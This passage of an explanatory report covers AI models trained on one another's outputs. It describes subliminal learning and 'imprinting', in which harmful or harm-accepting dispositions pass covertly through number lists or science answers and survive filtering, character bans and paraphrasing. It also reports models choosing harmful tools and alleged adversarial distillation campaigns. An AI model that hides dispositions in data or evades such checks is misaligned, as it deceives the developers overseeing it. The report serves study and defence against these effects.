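# AI systems that learn from one another: closed feedback loops and the loss of ethical properties along the chain

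## How AI systems come to learn from and rely on one another

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. For years developers built these models almost entirely from text that people had written, and paid people to judge the results. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of the text and the judging has come from other language models. Developers train one model on another's answers and use one model to grade another's work, and a chatbot that searches the web may repeat a page that a different chatbot wrote.

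Developers have practical reasons to let AI systems learn from one another. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), expert-written data is expensive and hard to scale up, and human feedback teaches a model less once the model performs about as well as the people supervising it. But if a developer has trained a model to refuse help with violence or to treat job applicants equally, those traits may not survive when the model's output is used to train another model. Systems that draw on one another may also never notice a mistake they share.

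### Training, fine-tuning and token probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" and a little on words like "a" or "located". The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. During training, developers feed the model existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the internal values that determine these probabilities, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable.

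Pretraining, the first and longest stage, trains a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues training on a far smaller set of chosen examples, perhaps a few thousand requests paired with good answers. It changes the same weights that pretraining set, so it can add a skill or a manner but also disturb what the model learned earlier. This matters particularly for ethical limits, because a trained refusal is in practice a high probability on the tokens that begin a refusal, and later training can lower that probability unintentionally.

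### Generated text on the web

Generated text can reach a new model through the web without anyone planning it. People publish the text, a crawler copies it, and a developer trains a model on the copy. The main public crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly scans the web and releases each scan as an open archive. Developers of the most widely used language models train on filtered versions of that archive.

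The most careful measurement so far comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans, from January 2019 to August 2026, and ran AI-text detection software on them. Such software misses some generated text and flags some human text, so they estimated both kinds of error, partly from scans that predate ChatGPT, and corrected the count. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

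Generated text is spread very unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages wholly in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov. The few hundred domains at the centre of the web's link network had a share of 11.6%, compared with 27.5% for the least connected domains. A developer who favours well-linked institutional sites should therefore take in much less generated text than one who trains on everything.

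Other counts differ widely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, though on over a third of the pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. Both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the detector Open Pangram, but Pew's team reported its flags without correction. That difference does not obviously explain a threefold gap in the English figures, so the 24% deserves some caution.

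The share is higher among new articles. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite classified about half of new English-language articles as primarily AI-generated, a proportion that has barely changed since early 2025. The share also depends heavily on what counts as AI-generated. Gandon (2026), writing to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, relayed a claim by the software company Ahrefs that, of 900,000 pages new in April 2025, 74.2% contained some generated text but only 2.5% were entirely generated.

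These numbers don't measure the share of generated text in a training set. Developers remove duplicates, filter for quality and weight some sources above others, so the proportion a new model learns from could be well above or below the proportion on the open web.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text or from its token probabilities, which carry more information because they also show how likely the alternatives were. A company distilling its own model has access to these probabilities, while a competitor using a public chat service usually gets little more than the text.

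Leading AI laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The statement is mainly about distillation by competitors. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

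OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, calls this adversarial distillation, meaning the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. The alleged volumes have grown since February. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* gives Anthropic's count of 28.8 million interactions by operators linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The broadcaster WDEZ later reported a count of more than 151 million between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the counts could include some interactions twice.

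The companies making these accusations have a commercial stake in them. Alibaba has denied wrongdoing, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The exchange counts measure traffic, an unknown part of which ended up in training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how widespread the practice is in China's AI sector. Anthropic also asserted that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This claim is close to the central question about such links, but the company published no measurements to support it.

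### Grades from other models

A developer can also train a model without showing it any example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer, or reward model, originally stood in for human raters, but a general-purpose language model with a written marking scheme can now do the same job. The trained model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, so it picks up the grader's standard of judgement, including its blind spots.

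Anthropic also reported a case of this in DeepSeek's alleged campaign. That campaign was by far the smallest of the three, at just over 150,000 exchanges, but in some of them Claude graded answers against a rubric and so served as the reward model for another company's training. Anthropic did not say how many exchanges were of this kind, and there seems to be no reliable figure for how much training across the industry now relies on AI grades. OpenAI described a similar development in a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. It wrote that Chinese developers had moved on to pipelines that combine generated data, data cleaning and preference optimisation, which trains a model towards whichever of several answers a judge ranks highest.

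Developers also use models' grades to choose training data. Yang and colleagues describe how the makers of FineWeb-Edu, a training set from 2024, had one of Meta's Llama models rate web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those ratings to filter the rest. A later system, Craw4LLM, uses a scoring model earlier in the process, to choose which pages to crawl. A model can therefore influence a training set even when people wrote all the text in it.

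### Facts and advice at run time

One AI system can rely on another without being trained on its output. When a user asks something, a chatbot with a search tool fetches pages, adds their text to its context (the material it works from for that one answer) and writes a reply. Its weights do not change, so the pages' influence normally ends with the conversation, but an error it repeats from them reaches the user at once.

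*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports an audit of four generative search engines on 712 English-language questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers ran a detector on the pages the engines cited and found that some were AI-generated. Readers tend to treat a citation as a check against something outside the system, but that check is weaker than it looks when a model wrote the cited page.

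The responses an AI system gives to users can also be used later to train another system. According to WDEZ, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek routed live customer conversations through Claude and then used Claude's responses as training data.

### Links, chains and loops

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models that learn from one another as a directed graph. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. The same kind of graph can also represent models that grade or advise one another.

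Suppose system A writes descriptions of wild mushroom species, and system B trains on those descriptions and answers foragers' questions. The connection from A to B is a link. System C trains on B's answers and writes a field guide, which makes A, B and C a chain. Whatever C has from A, it has through B. If A's developer then trains the next version of A on C's field guide, the chain becomes a loop. The loop is open if, for instance, a mycologist sends A's developer freshly identified specimens every autumn. It is closed when she stops and no other person, measurement or human document reaches any of the three systems.

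Suppose also that A once described a poisonous mushroom as edible. In the chain, the error moves in one direction, and someone who goes back to A's original material can find where it began. In the closed loop, the error returns to A looking as if it came from a separate field guide. All three systems then describe the mushroom as safe on the basis of a single mistaken description.

Wu and colleagues prove, for linear regression and a broader family of statistical estimators, that the shape of the graph governs model collapse, the loss of accuracy and diversity under repeated training on generated data. A model escapes collapse when it receives information from a stable source, directly or through other models, and does not learn from any model that is cut off from every such source. In one of their illustrations, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because it also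 learns from a neighbour that trains only on its own output.

Two of the framework's assumptions limit how far it applies to ethics. It assumes that all models try to learn the same target, so it does not cover systems whose developers set different ethical limits. It also counts a model that has stopped updating as a stable source, alongside real data. Such a model's errors will not grow, but they will remain.

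Real chains of models trained on one another's outputs are hard to confirm. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the US company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Together with Anthropic's allegations against Moonshot, this would suggest a chain from Claude to Kimi to Inkling. But the first link is a disputed accusation, the evidence for the second is second-hand, and nobody has shown that Claude's outputs were used to train Kimi K2.5.

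Feedback loops that run through the web are more likely to be partly open than closed, since any new crawl brings in some human writing. But it is hard to tell which writing is human. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that AI-generated material has entered benchmark datasets and even the annotations that crowd workers supply as human judgement.

### Measuring ethical properties

For tracing along a chain of AI systems, an ethical property is a disposition that a test can quantify, such as refusing harmful requests, avoiding harm, telling the truth, or treating groups fairly. Whether a model holds values in any deeper sense is a separate question. Four measures are common, and each leaves something out.

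SORRY-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, consists of more than 400 unsafe requests spread evenly over more than 40 topics. Its compliance rate is the share of these requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A model that refuses everything, even harmless requests for recipes, would get the best possible score of zero. The rate also doesn't measure whether an answer would help a criminal, and the benchmark tests requests one at a time, though a patient user might get further over a long conversation. The benchmark's grader is itself a fine-tuned language model, so the measurement adds another model to the chain.

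ManagerBench, a benchmark from 2025, gives a model the role of a manager who must choose between two options. One meets an operational goal but harms people, and the other avoids the harm but does worse on the goal. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the safe option. A control set, in which only objects are harmed, identifies models that avoid any damage at all. But the scenarios state the harm in advance, while in ordinary work a system would have to notice it unprompted. A model's choices on a questionnaire may also differ from what it does with real tools.

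TruthfulQA, from 2021, has 817 questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who swallow watermelon seeds. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" therefore passes, so the benchmark scores informativeness separately. The test cannot distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that states something its training data contradicts. The questions have also been public for five years, so recent models may well have been trained on the answers.

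Gaps between groups can be measured without a particular benchmark. If a system recommends loans for 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. A system with no gap can still treat everyone badly. There is also more than one gap to measure. When groups differ in how often they repay, equal approval rates will generally come with unequal error rates, and somebody has to decide which inequality matters more.

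### KL divergence

Benchmarks sample a limited set of situations. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the probabilities of two models directly, wherever both can process the same text. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

One takes the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's two probabilities, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability under P. The result is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

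Suppose a teacher model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time and answers it 10% of the time, while its student refuses 60% of the time and answers 40%. With the teacher as P and the student as Q, the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.31. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so one has to state which comes first.

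Developers minimize the divergence in distillation and use it as a penalty in fine-tuning to keep a model near its starting point. A low value is less reassuring than it seems. If the teacher answers the harmful request 1% of the time and the student 3%, the student gives three times as many harmful answers, but the divergence is only about 0.009, roughly a twenty-fifth of the value in the first example.

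## What a student model takes from its teacher besides the task

Developers distil a model to pass on a skill, such as solving chemistry problems. But the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, including features that have nothing to do with chemistry. If the teacher would accept injuries to meet a delivery deadline, that disposition might slightly change how it words a chemistry answer, and a student that imitates the wording might acquire the disposition too. Several research groups have tested this and found that it can happen, but they disagree about how much the effect depends on how they trained their students.

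### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from its teacher through data whose content is unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. In their best-known experiment, a teacher model passed on its preference for a certain animal through lists of numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the same procedure. They told the teacher, in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discarded every completion that contained anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 completions that passed this filter. The student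 never saw the instruction about cats. Finally, they asked the student for its favourite animal 100 times in each of 50 wordings.

Before this training, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, made by Alibaba, named cats in 9.5% of its answers. Afterwards, when tested with the same standard system prompt used in training, it named them in up to 39.0%, though the training data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent transfer in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but less consistent results in open models. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in Meta's Llama 3.1.

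Numbers can carry a preference because the system prompt slightly shifts all of the teacher's token probabilities, including those of digits. After a given sequence, a teacher prompted to love cats might write a 4 where the same model without the prompt would write a 5. No reader could connect that 4 with cats, but the student's weights have to change to make it more likely. If the student is a copy of the same model, that change can also make "cat" more likely as a favourite animal.

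Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, also tried the method with a harmful trait instead of a fondness for cats, using a system prompt that made the teacher evil. They again trained the students only on numbers, then asked them 300 open questions. Language-model judges rated 2.0% of answers unsafe for a control student, whose teacher had no such prompt. The rate was 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 examples from the evil teacher, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000. Human annotators gave similar figures, 3.3% for the control and 38.0% for the largest dataset. When asked how to make a quick buck, the control student suggested selling unused belongings online, while the 40,000-example student suggested online scams.

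The same students were about as likely as before to begin their response to a harmful request with a word like "Sorry". A developer who tested only for refusals could therefore have missed the change.

More data also made the transferred trait more specific. With few examples, a student of a teacher that preferred tigers might come to prefer lions. Dong and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the student's preference for the intended animal grew more than its preference for any other in 2 cases with 1,000 examples and in 14 with 40,000. The number of distinct examples mattered even when the researchers repeated examples to keep training at 60,000 rows. A developer who checks generated data by training a test student on a small sample may therefore find no trait, or the wrong one.

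Transfer between model families was mostly weaker and noisier, but it still occurred. In one test, the researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, removed every model name from its outputs and trained Google's Gemma on what remained. With 100,000 examples, Gemma ranked GPT first among possible names for itself.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation shows why a student that starts as a copy of the teacher is particularly receptive. Let w stand for the student's weights and w + D for the teacher's, where D is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Both models process the same input. The student's output is f(w), a list of numbers such as the scores it assigns to possible next tokens. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If D is small, the teacher's output is approximately

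f(w + D) ≈ f(w) + JD.

Suppose the student trains to reduce half the squared difference between the two outputs. The gradient of that error with respect to the student's weights is −J′JD, where J′ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so one small step of size η changes them by

Δw = ηJ′JD.

Multiplying this step by D shows whether it points towards the teacher:

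D′Δw = ηD′J′JD = η‖JD‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step has a component towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ, and the student does not change when they agree. This holds for any input, including numbers, chemistry questions and random noise, as long as the teacher's change D affects the output at all.

The result applies to the weights taken together, so a particular trait can still move the wrong way. Take a model with two weights, a teacher with D = (0.1, 0.3), and an input for which the output is the first weight minus the second. Then JD is −0.2 and J′JD is (−0.2, 0.2). The student's second weight moves towards the teacher's and its first moves away, but the product with D is still positive, at −0.02 + 0.06 = 0.04. If the first weight controlled the trait, training on this input would weaken the trait in the student. More varied inputs constrain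 more directions at once, which fits Dong and colleagues' finding that distinct examples make the trait more specific.

The argument no longer holds if the student starts from weights unrelated to the teacher's. The difference between their outputs then reflects everything that separates the two models, most of which has nothing to do with the trait, so the product could be positive or negative. Even with a shared start, the guarantee covers only one small training step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands.

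Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, and Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested its limits in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits with the ten digit outputs. The student starts with the same random weights, receives only images of random noise, and learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It then classifies 54% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though its digit outputs received no training signal.

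The transfer disappeared when the researchers trained the teacher in larger steps, so that its weights moved far from the shared starting point. One such teacher classified 94.8% of digits correctly, but its student classified only 10.4% correctly. Averaging the outputs of teachers with different starting weights also weakened the effect. Student accuracy in those runs was 64% with one teacher, 35% with two and 20% with five. Chauhan and Shah suggest distilling from several teachers as a defence, but have not tested it on language models. It is also unknown whether such a mixture would still pass on the skill the developer wants.

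### Imprinting

The calculation gives no reason to expect a trait to pass between models with different starting weights. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) nevertheless found such transfer, using the kind of data that developers distil in practice. They call the resulting shift in the student's behaviour imprinting.

The researchers made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, by training them on the same 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, where a planned change carries a two per cent chance of injury, the harm-avoiding variant learned to wait until the risk was gone and the harm-accepting variant learned to go ahead. During training, the researchers also pushed each model's internal state toward the opposite ending to make the intended choice robust. On ManagerBench, the test in which a model must choose between an operational goal and people's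 safety, the original model avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding variant in 56.3% and the harm-accepting variant in 24.9%. Scores for general ability and for compliance with harmful requests did not change significantly.

The teachers then answered questions in science, mathematics and engineering. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher variant, including a control, had answered correctly at least once, and took each source teacher's first correct answer. This left 6,943 questions with three matching sets of answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained three students on these sets: Qwen2.5-7B (an older model related to the teacher but with different weights), Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. They then repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table shows the students' harm avoidance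 in per cent.

| Teacher model | Student | Before distillation | After harm-accepting teacher | After original teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 31 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14 | 19 | 25 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 28 | 45 | 52 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 31 | 27 | 44 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Ministral-8B | 14 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
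| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 30 | 31 | 31 |

With the Qwen3 teachers, all three students followed the expected order. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, but Tang and Yen repeated the two largest contrasts with different random seeds. The averages over three runs were 32% against 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30% against 50% for Granite. The gap varied by up to nine points between runs but never came close to zero.

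The Mistral teachers had much less influence. Granite ended up at about 30% with either one, and Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than from the original. A smaller difference between the teachers does not easily explain this, because the two Mistral variants differed by 27 points in harm avoidance, nearly as much as the 31 points between the Qwen3 variants. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. For now, nobody can predict from a teacher's behaviour alone how much of it a given student will acquire.

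The "before" column shows that testing a model before and after distillation can miss imprinting. No student of the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher fell significantly below its starting level of harm avoidance, and Ministral even improved. But the original teacher's answers raised harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points, and the harm-accepting teacher's answers produced little of that gain. A developer would have seen this loss only by comparing the student with one trained on a better teacher's answers.

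Part of the shift is general caution. Qwen2.5-7B accepted damage to objects to achieve the goal in 93.5% of the control scenarios before distillation, and in 85.4% after learning from the harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher.

Tang and Yen measured students' compliance with two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, and found that harm-accepting teachers did not reliably produce more compliant students. Distillation itself made a larger difference. After training on the original Qwen3 teacher's science answers, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 34% to 49%, while Granite's fell from 33% to 25%. Anthropic has asserted that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teacher's safeguards. These results suggest that the outcome depends a good deal on the student, at least when the data contain no refusals to copy.

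The students' tool choices shifted in the same direction as their questionnaire answers, though less clearly. In a test of tool use, the permitted tool keeps failing and the model can switch to one whose name makes the harm obvious. When its teacher was harm-accepting, Granite called the harmful tool in 75% of the scenarios in which it used any tool, compared with 68% when its teacher was harm-avoiding. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 31% and 26%. The Granite comparison depends on how one scores unfinished scenarios, and Qwen2.5-7B often called no tool.

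Imprinting doesn't require text from the teacher. In another experiment, the students wrote their own answers to the same questions, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each token. Training then reduced the KL divergence from the student to the teacher on those answers. Averaged over three runs, harm avoidance was 28.4% under the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% under the harm-avoiding one for Qwen2.5-7B, and 33.4% and 42.5% for Granite. The gaps are smaller than with teacher-written answers, but a model that only scores another's answers can evidently still pass on some of its own tendency to accept or avoid harm.

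### Divergence tokens

If correct science answers carry a disposition towards harm, their wording must differ somewhere between the teachers. A divergence token is a position in a text where two teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Tang and Yen took an answer written by one teacher and gave both teachers its text up to each position. They marked the position if the teacher that wrote the answer would choose the actual next token and the other teacher would choose a different one.

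Only about 2% of positions met this condition. Most of these tokens were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting, and none of the forty most frequent for either teacher was related to harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. A filter that removes suspicious words would not catch these tokens, because whether a word is informative depends on the sentence.

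Tang and Yen then trained new students on the full answers but left the divergence tokens out of the training loss, the error that training reduces. For comparison, they trained others with the same number of other positions left out at random. Excluding the divergence tokens instead of random positions reduced the gap in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students from 26.1 to 9.5 points (64%) for Granite and from 27.1 to 19.6 points (28%) for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on new science questions did not change significantly.

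The Granite result is convincing. The Qwen2.5-7B reduction of 7.5 points is smaller than the nine-point spread across random seeds for the same student, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figure. In both cases a significant gap remained. Simon Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that excluding divergence tokens largely suppressed the transfer of preferences through number lists. Worked answers apparently hold more of the disposition outside those tokens, perhaps in the order of the argument or the considerations it mentions.

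Excluding these tokens is also hard in practice. The developer needs both the suspect teacher and a version of it with a different disposition, and has to know which disposition to look for.

### Filtering, banning and rewriting the data

A content filter is little help to a developer who receives data from an unknown teacher, because imprinting and subliminal learning both occur in data that have passed one. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tried a stricter method. They compared a teacher that had a trait with a neutral one, found the character that the teacher with the trait overused most at a given position, and banned it. Then they generated new data and repeated the comparison.

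Kim and Choi tested 16 traits, eight rare animals and eight emotions, with two small models and six formats such as numbers, punctuation and strings of DNA letters. In 102 of 192 combinations, banning the first overused character led the teacher to overuse a new one. This never happened in 24 runs with neutral prompts. A teacher that loved slugs, for instance, wrote slightly too many 8s as the second digit of its numbers. When the researchers banned those 8s, it wrote too many 3s as the third digit, and when they banned those too, it wrote too many 8s there. When they banned digits altogether, a snail-loving teacher wrote "snail". After they banned that word as well, it wrote fragments of it.

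Banning characters reduced what a student learned much more than it reduced the differences between teachers' outputs. Under the widest ban, the outputs of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher still differed 81% as much in their character frequencies as before, but the preference a student acquired was only a quarter as strong as without the ban. The traces that remain in the data are therefore a poor guide to how much of the trait will transfer. Such a ban might be tolerable in lists of numbers, but it would ruin a chemistry answer.

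Kim and Choi also looked for the trait inside the teacher and identified a small set of internal components that produce it in the output. Altering the activity of these components while the teacher generated ordinary numbers halved how much of the trait the student learned. Altering the same number of random components had no detectable effect. The method requires access to the teacher's internals, so a company that only buys or collects another model's text cannot use it. It is also not yet known whether the method works for a disposition such as accepting harm, which may involve more components than a fondness for snails.

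Rewriting is more practical, since any model can paraphrase any text. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models rewrite all the Qwen3 teachers' answers, then trained every student on each version. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting one, though the difference was under four points for Ministral trained on its own paraphrases. The paraphrases preserved much of the original pattern. When Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, over 60% of the words from divergence positions were again divergence tokens in the new text, compared with 6% to 12% of words from random positions.

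The rewriter also influenced the student. Ministral had the lowest harm avoidance of the three before any training, at 14%. Training on the harm-avoiding teacher's unedited answers raised the Qwen2.5-7B student's harm avoidance by 23 points, but training on Ministral's rewrites of those answers left it 10 points below its starting level. A developer who has a second model rewrite the teacher's data is in effect adding a second teacher, and should check that model's behaviour as carefully as the first one's.

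Mixing sources worked better. Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's answers to the same questions. When they replaced half, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose from 31% to 47%, statistically indistinguishable from that of a student trained only on the original teacher. For Granite, they had to replace three quarters. This is reassuring when a bad source supplies a modest part of the data, but only if the rest comes from a better source.

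### Preference training after distillation

Developers usually give a model some safety training after it has learned its skills. Tang and Yen tested whether this training erases what a student picked up from its teacher besides the task. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers to a request more probable relative to the worse one. They applied it to students of the original and the harm-accepting Qwen3 teachers, using 5,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety preferences.

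DPO training increased harm avoidance and reduced compliance with harmful requests in all four students. Harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's students rose from 31% to 39% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28% to 66% for Granite. The original teacher's students also improved, to 52% and 73%, so the gap between the two teachers' students shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite.

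After DPO, Granite avoided harm far more often than it did before any distillation, and more often than the student of the harm-avoiding teacher did without DPO. In absolute terms, the safety training more than repaired the damage. The remaining seven-point difference matters more to a developer who has to choose between two sources of data or who plans to use the student as a teacher.

Tang and Yen also tried DPO with 5,000 pairs written in the style of ManagerBench, half about harm to people and half about damage to property alone. The students learned to protect people without becoming so reluctant to damage objects. However, their harm avoidance mostly rose less than with the general pairs, and their compliance with harmful requests did not change significantly.

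Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 responses from the same safety collection made the students much less safe. Harm avoidance fell to between 3% and 8% in all four, and compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to between 77% and 81%. Evidently, fine-tuning a newly distilled model on a dataset labeled as safety data does not guarantee that the model becomes safer.

### Low-rank adapters and the dispute over them

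The students of Nief and colleagues, of Dong and colleagues and of Tang and Yen have something in common that may matter a great deal. The researchers did not adjust all of their weights. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

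W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the size of the addition. The number r is the rank. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 64,000. A low rank saves memory and also restricts the kinds of change that training can make.

Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and found that subliminal learning first rises and then falls as the rank increases. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and disappeared by rank 128. The preference for owls peaked at rank 64, where the student named owls in 21.4% of answers, compared with 1.3% before training. By rank 256, the figure had fallen to 2.1%. The effect also disappeared with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, so the paper's title calls subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA.

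Nief and colleagues suggest that the student can fit the teacher's numbers in more than one way. It can learn the digit frequencies directly, or it can acquire the preference that produced them. An adapter of very low rank may be too limited to do either. At a middling rank, the preference may be the most compact solution available, and at higher ranks the student learns the frequencies directly. Some of their evidence supports this. At ranks below 64, when transfer occurred, a single direction of change in each adapted matrix reproduced most of the effect. But they don't explain why some training runs produce the preference and others don't.

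The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen models come with a default system prompt that states their name and maker, and the students trained with it. When the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the owl preference at rank 64 fell from 21.4% to 1.0%. It was 1.6% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it on everywhere except at that word removed nearly all of it. On this evidence, the student had acquired a habit tied to a few familiar tokens rather than a general preference for owls.

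The same may not hold for imprinting. If it did, the danger would be limited, because developers could avoid imprinting by training all the weights, or might find that it vanished in any setting that did not resemble the training data. But the two studies differ in almost everything that could matter. Nief and colleagues gave the teacher its trait with a prompt, passed it through numbers to a copy of the same model, and asked for a favourite animal. Tang and Yen trained the trait into the teacher's weights, passed it through hundreds of words of reasoning per question to students with different weights, and measured choices about harm. They trained every student at rank 64, well within the range where Nief and colleagues saw strong effects, so neither their results nor those of Dong and colleagues can show what full fine-tuning would do.

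Two pieces of evidence suggest that the phenomenon is not entirely a by-product of adapters. First, Chauhan and Shah trained all the weights in their digit classifier, and its student still acquired an ability from meaningless outputs. However, that student matched the teacher's exact output probabilities, which carry more information than a list of sampled numbers, and a network with three layers of weights is very different from a language model. Second, imprinting seems less sensitive to context. ManagerBench has its own system prompt and its scenarios look nothing like science questions, yet the students' choices still differed by source.

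Imprinting may be ordinary style learning rather than subliminal learning. A teacher that weighs risks against benefits in a certain way may also reason a little differently about chemistry, and any capable student could pick up that way of reasoning. This would explain why the effect crosses between model families, persists after paraphrasing, and partly remains when the divergence tokens are excluded. A shared starting point and a particular adapter rank would then matter much less. This explanation would not obviously account for why the Mistral teachers had so little influence on Granite.

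The experiment that would do the most to settle the matter is a repeat of the imprinting study at ranks from 2 to 512 and with full fine-tuning, testing each student's harm avoidance under several system prompts. Running the number-list experiment with full fine-tuning on 100,000 or more examples would also help, since Nief and colleagues used 10,000 and Dong and colleagues found that the amount of data changes the result. If the gap in harm avoidance closed under full fine-tuning, imprinting would mainly concern developers who train with adapters. That is still a large group, as Nief and colleagues note that commercial fine-tuning services commonly use them. If the gap stayed open, the fragility that Nief and colleagues found would be specific to number lists and prompted preferences, and developers would have to treat the teacher's character as part of the training data.

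## What is left after several generations of teachers and students

Most research on inherited traits covers only one step, from teacher to student. In a longer chain, the student would become the next teacher. A trait that weakens at each step might vanish within a few generations, or it might fade so slowly that the length of the chain hardly matters.

### A fixed share per link

The simplest model assumes that every student keeps the same share r of its teacher's trait. If the first teacher has the trait at strength x₀, the strength after n links is

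xₙ = rⁿx₀.

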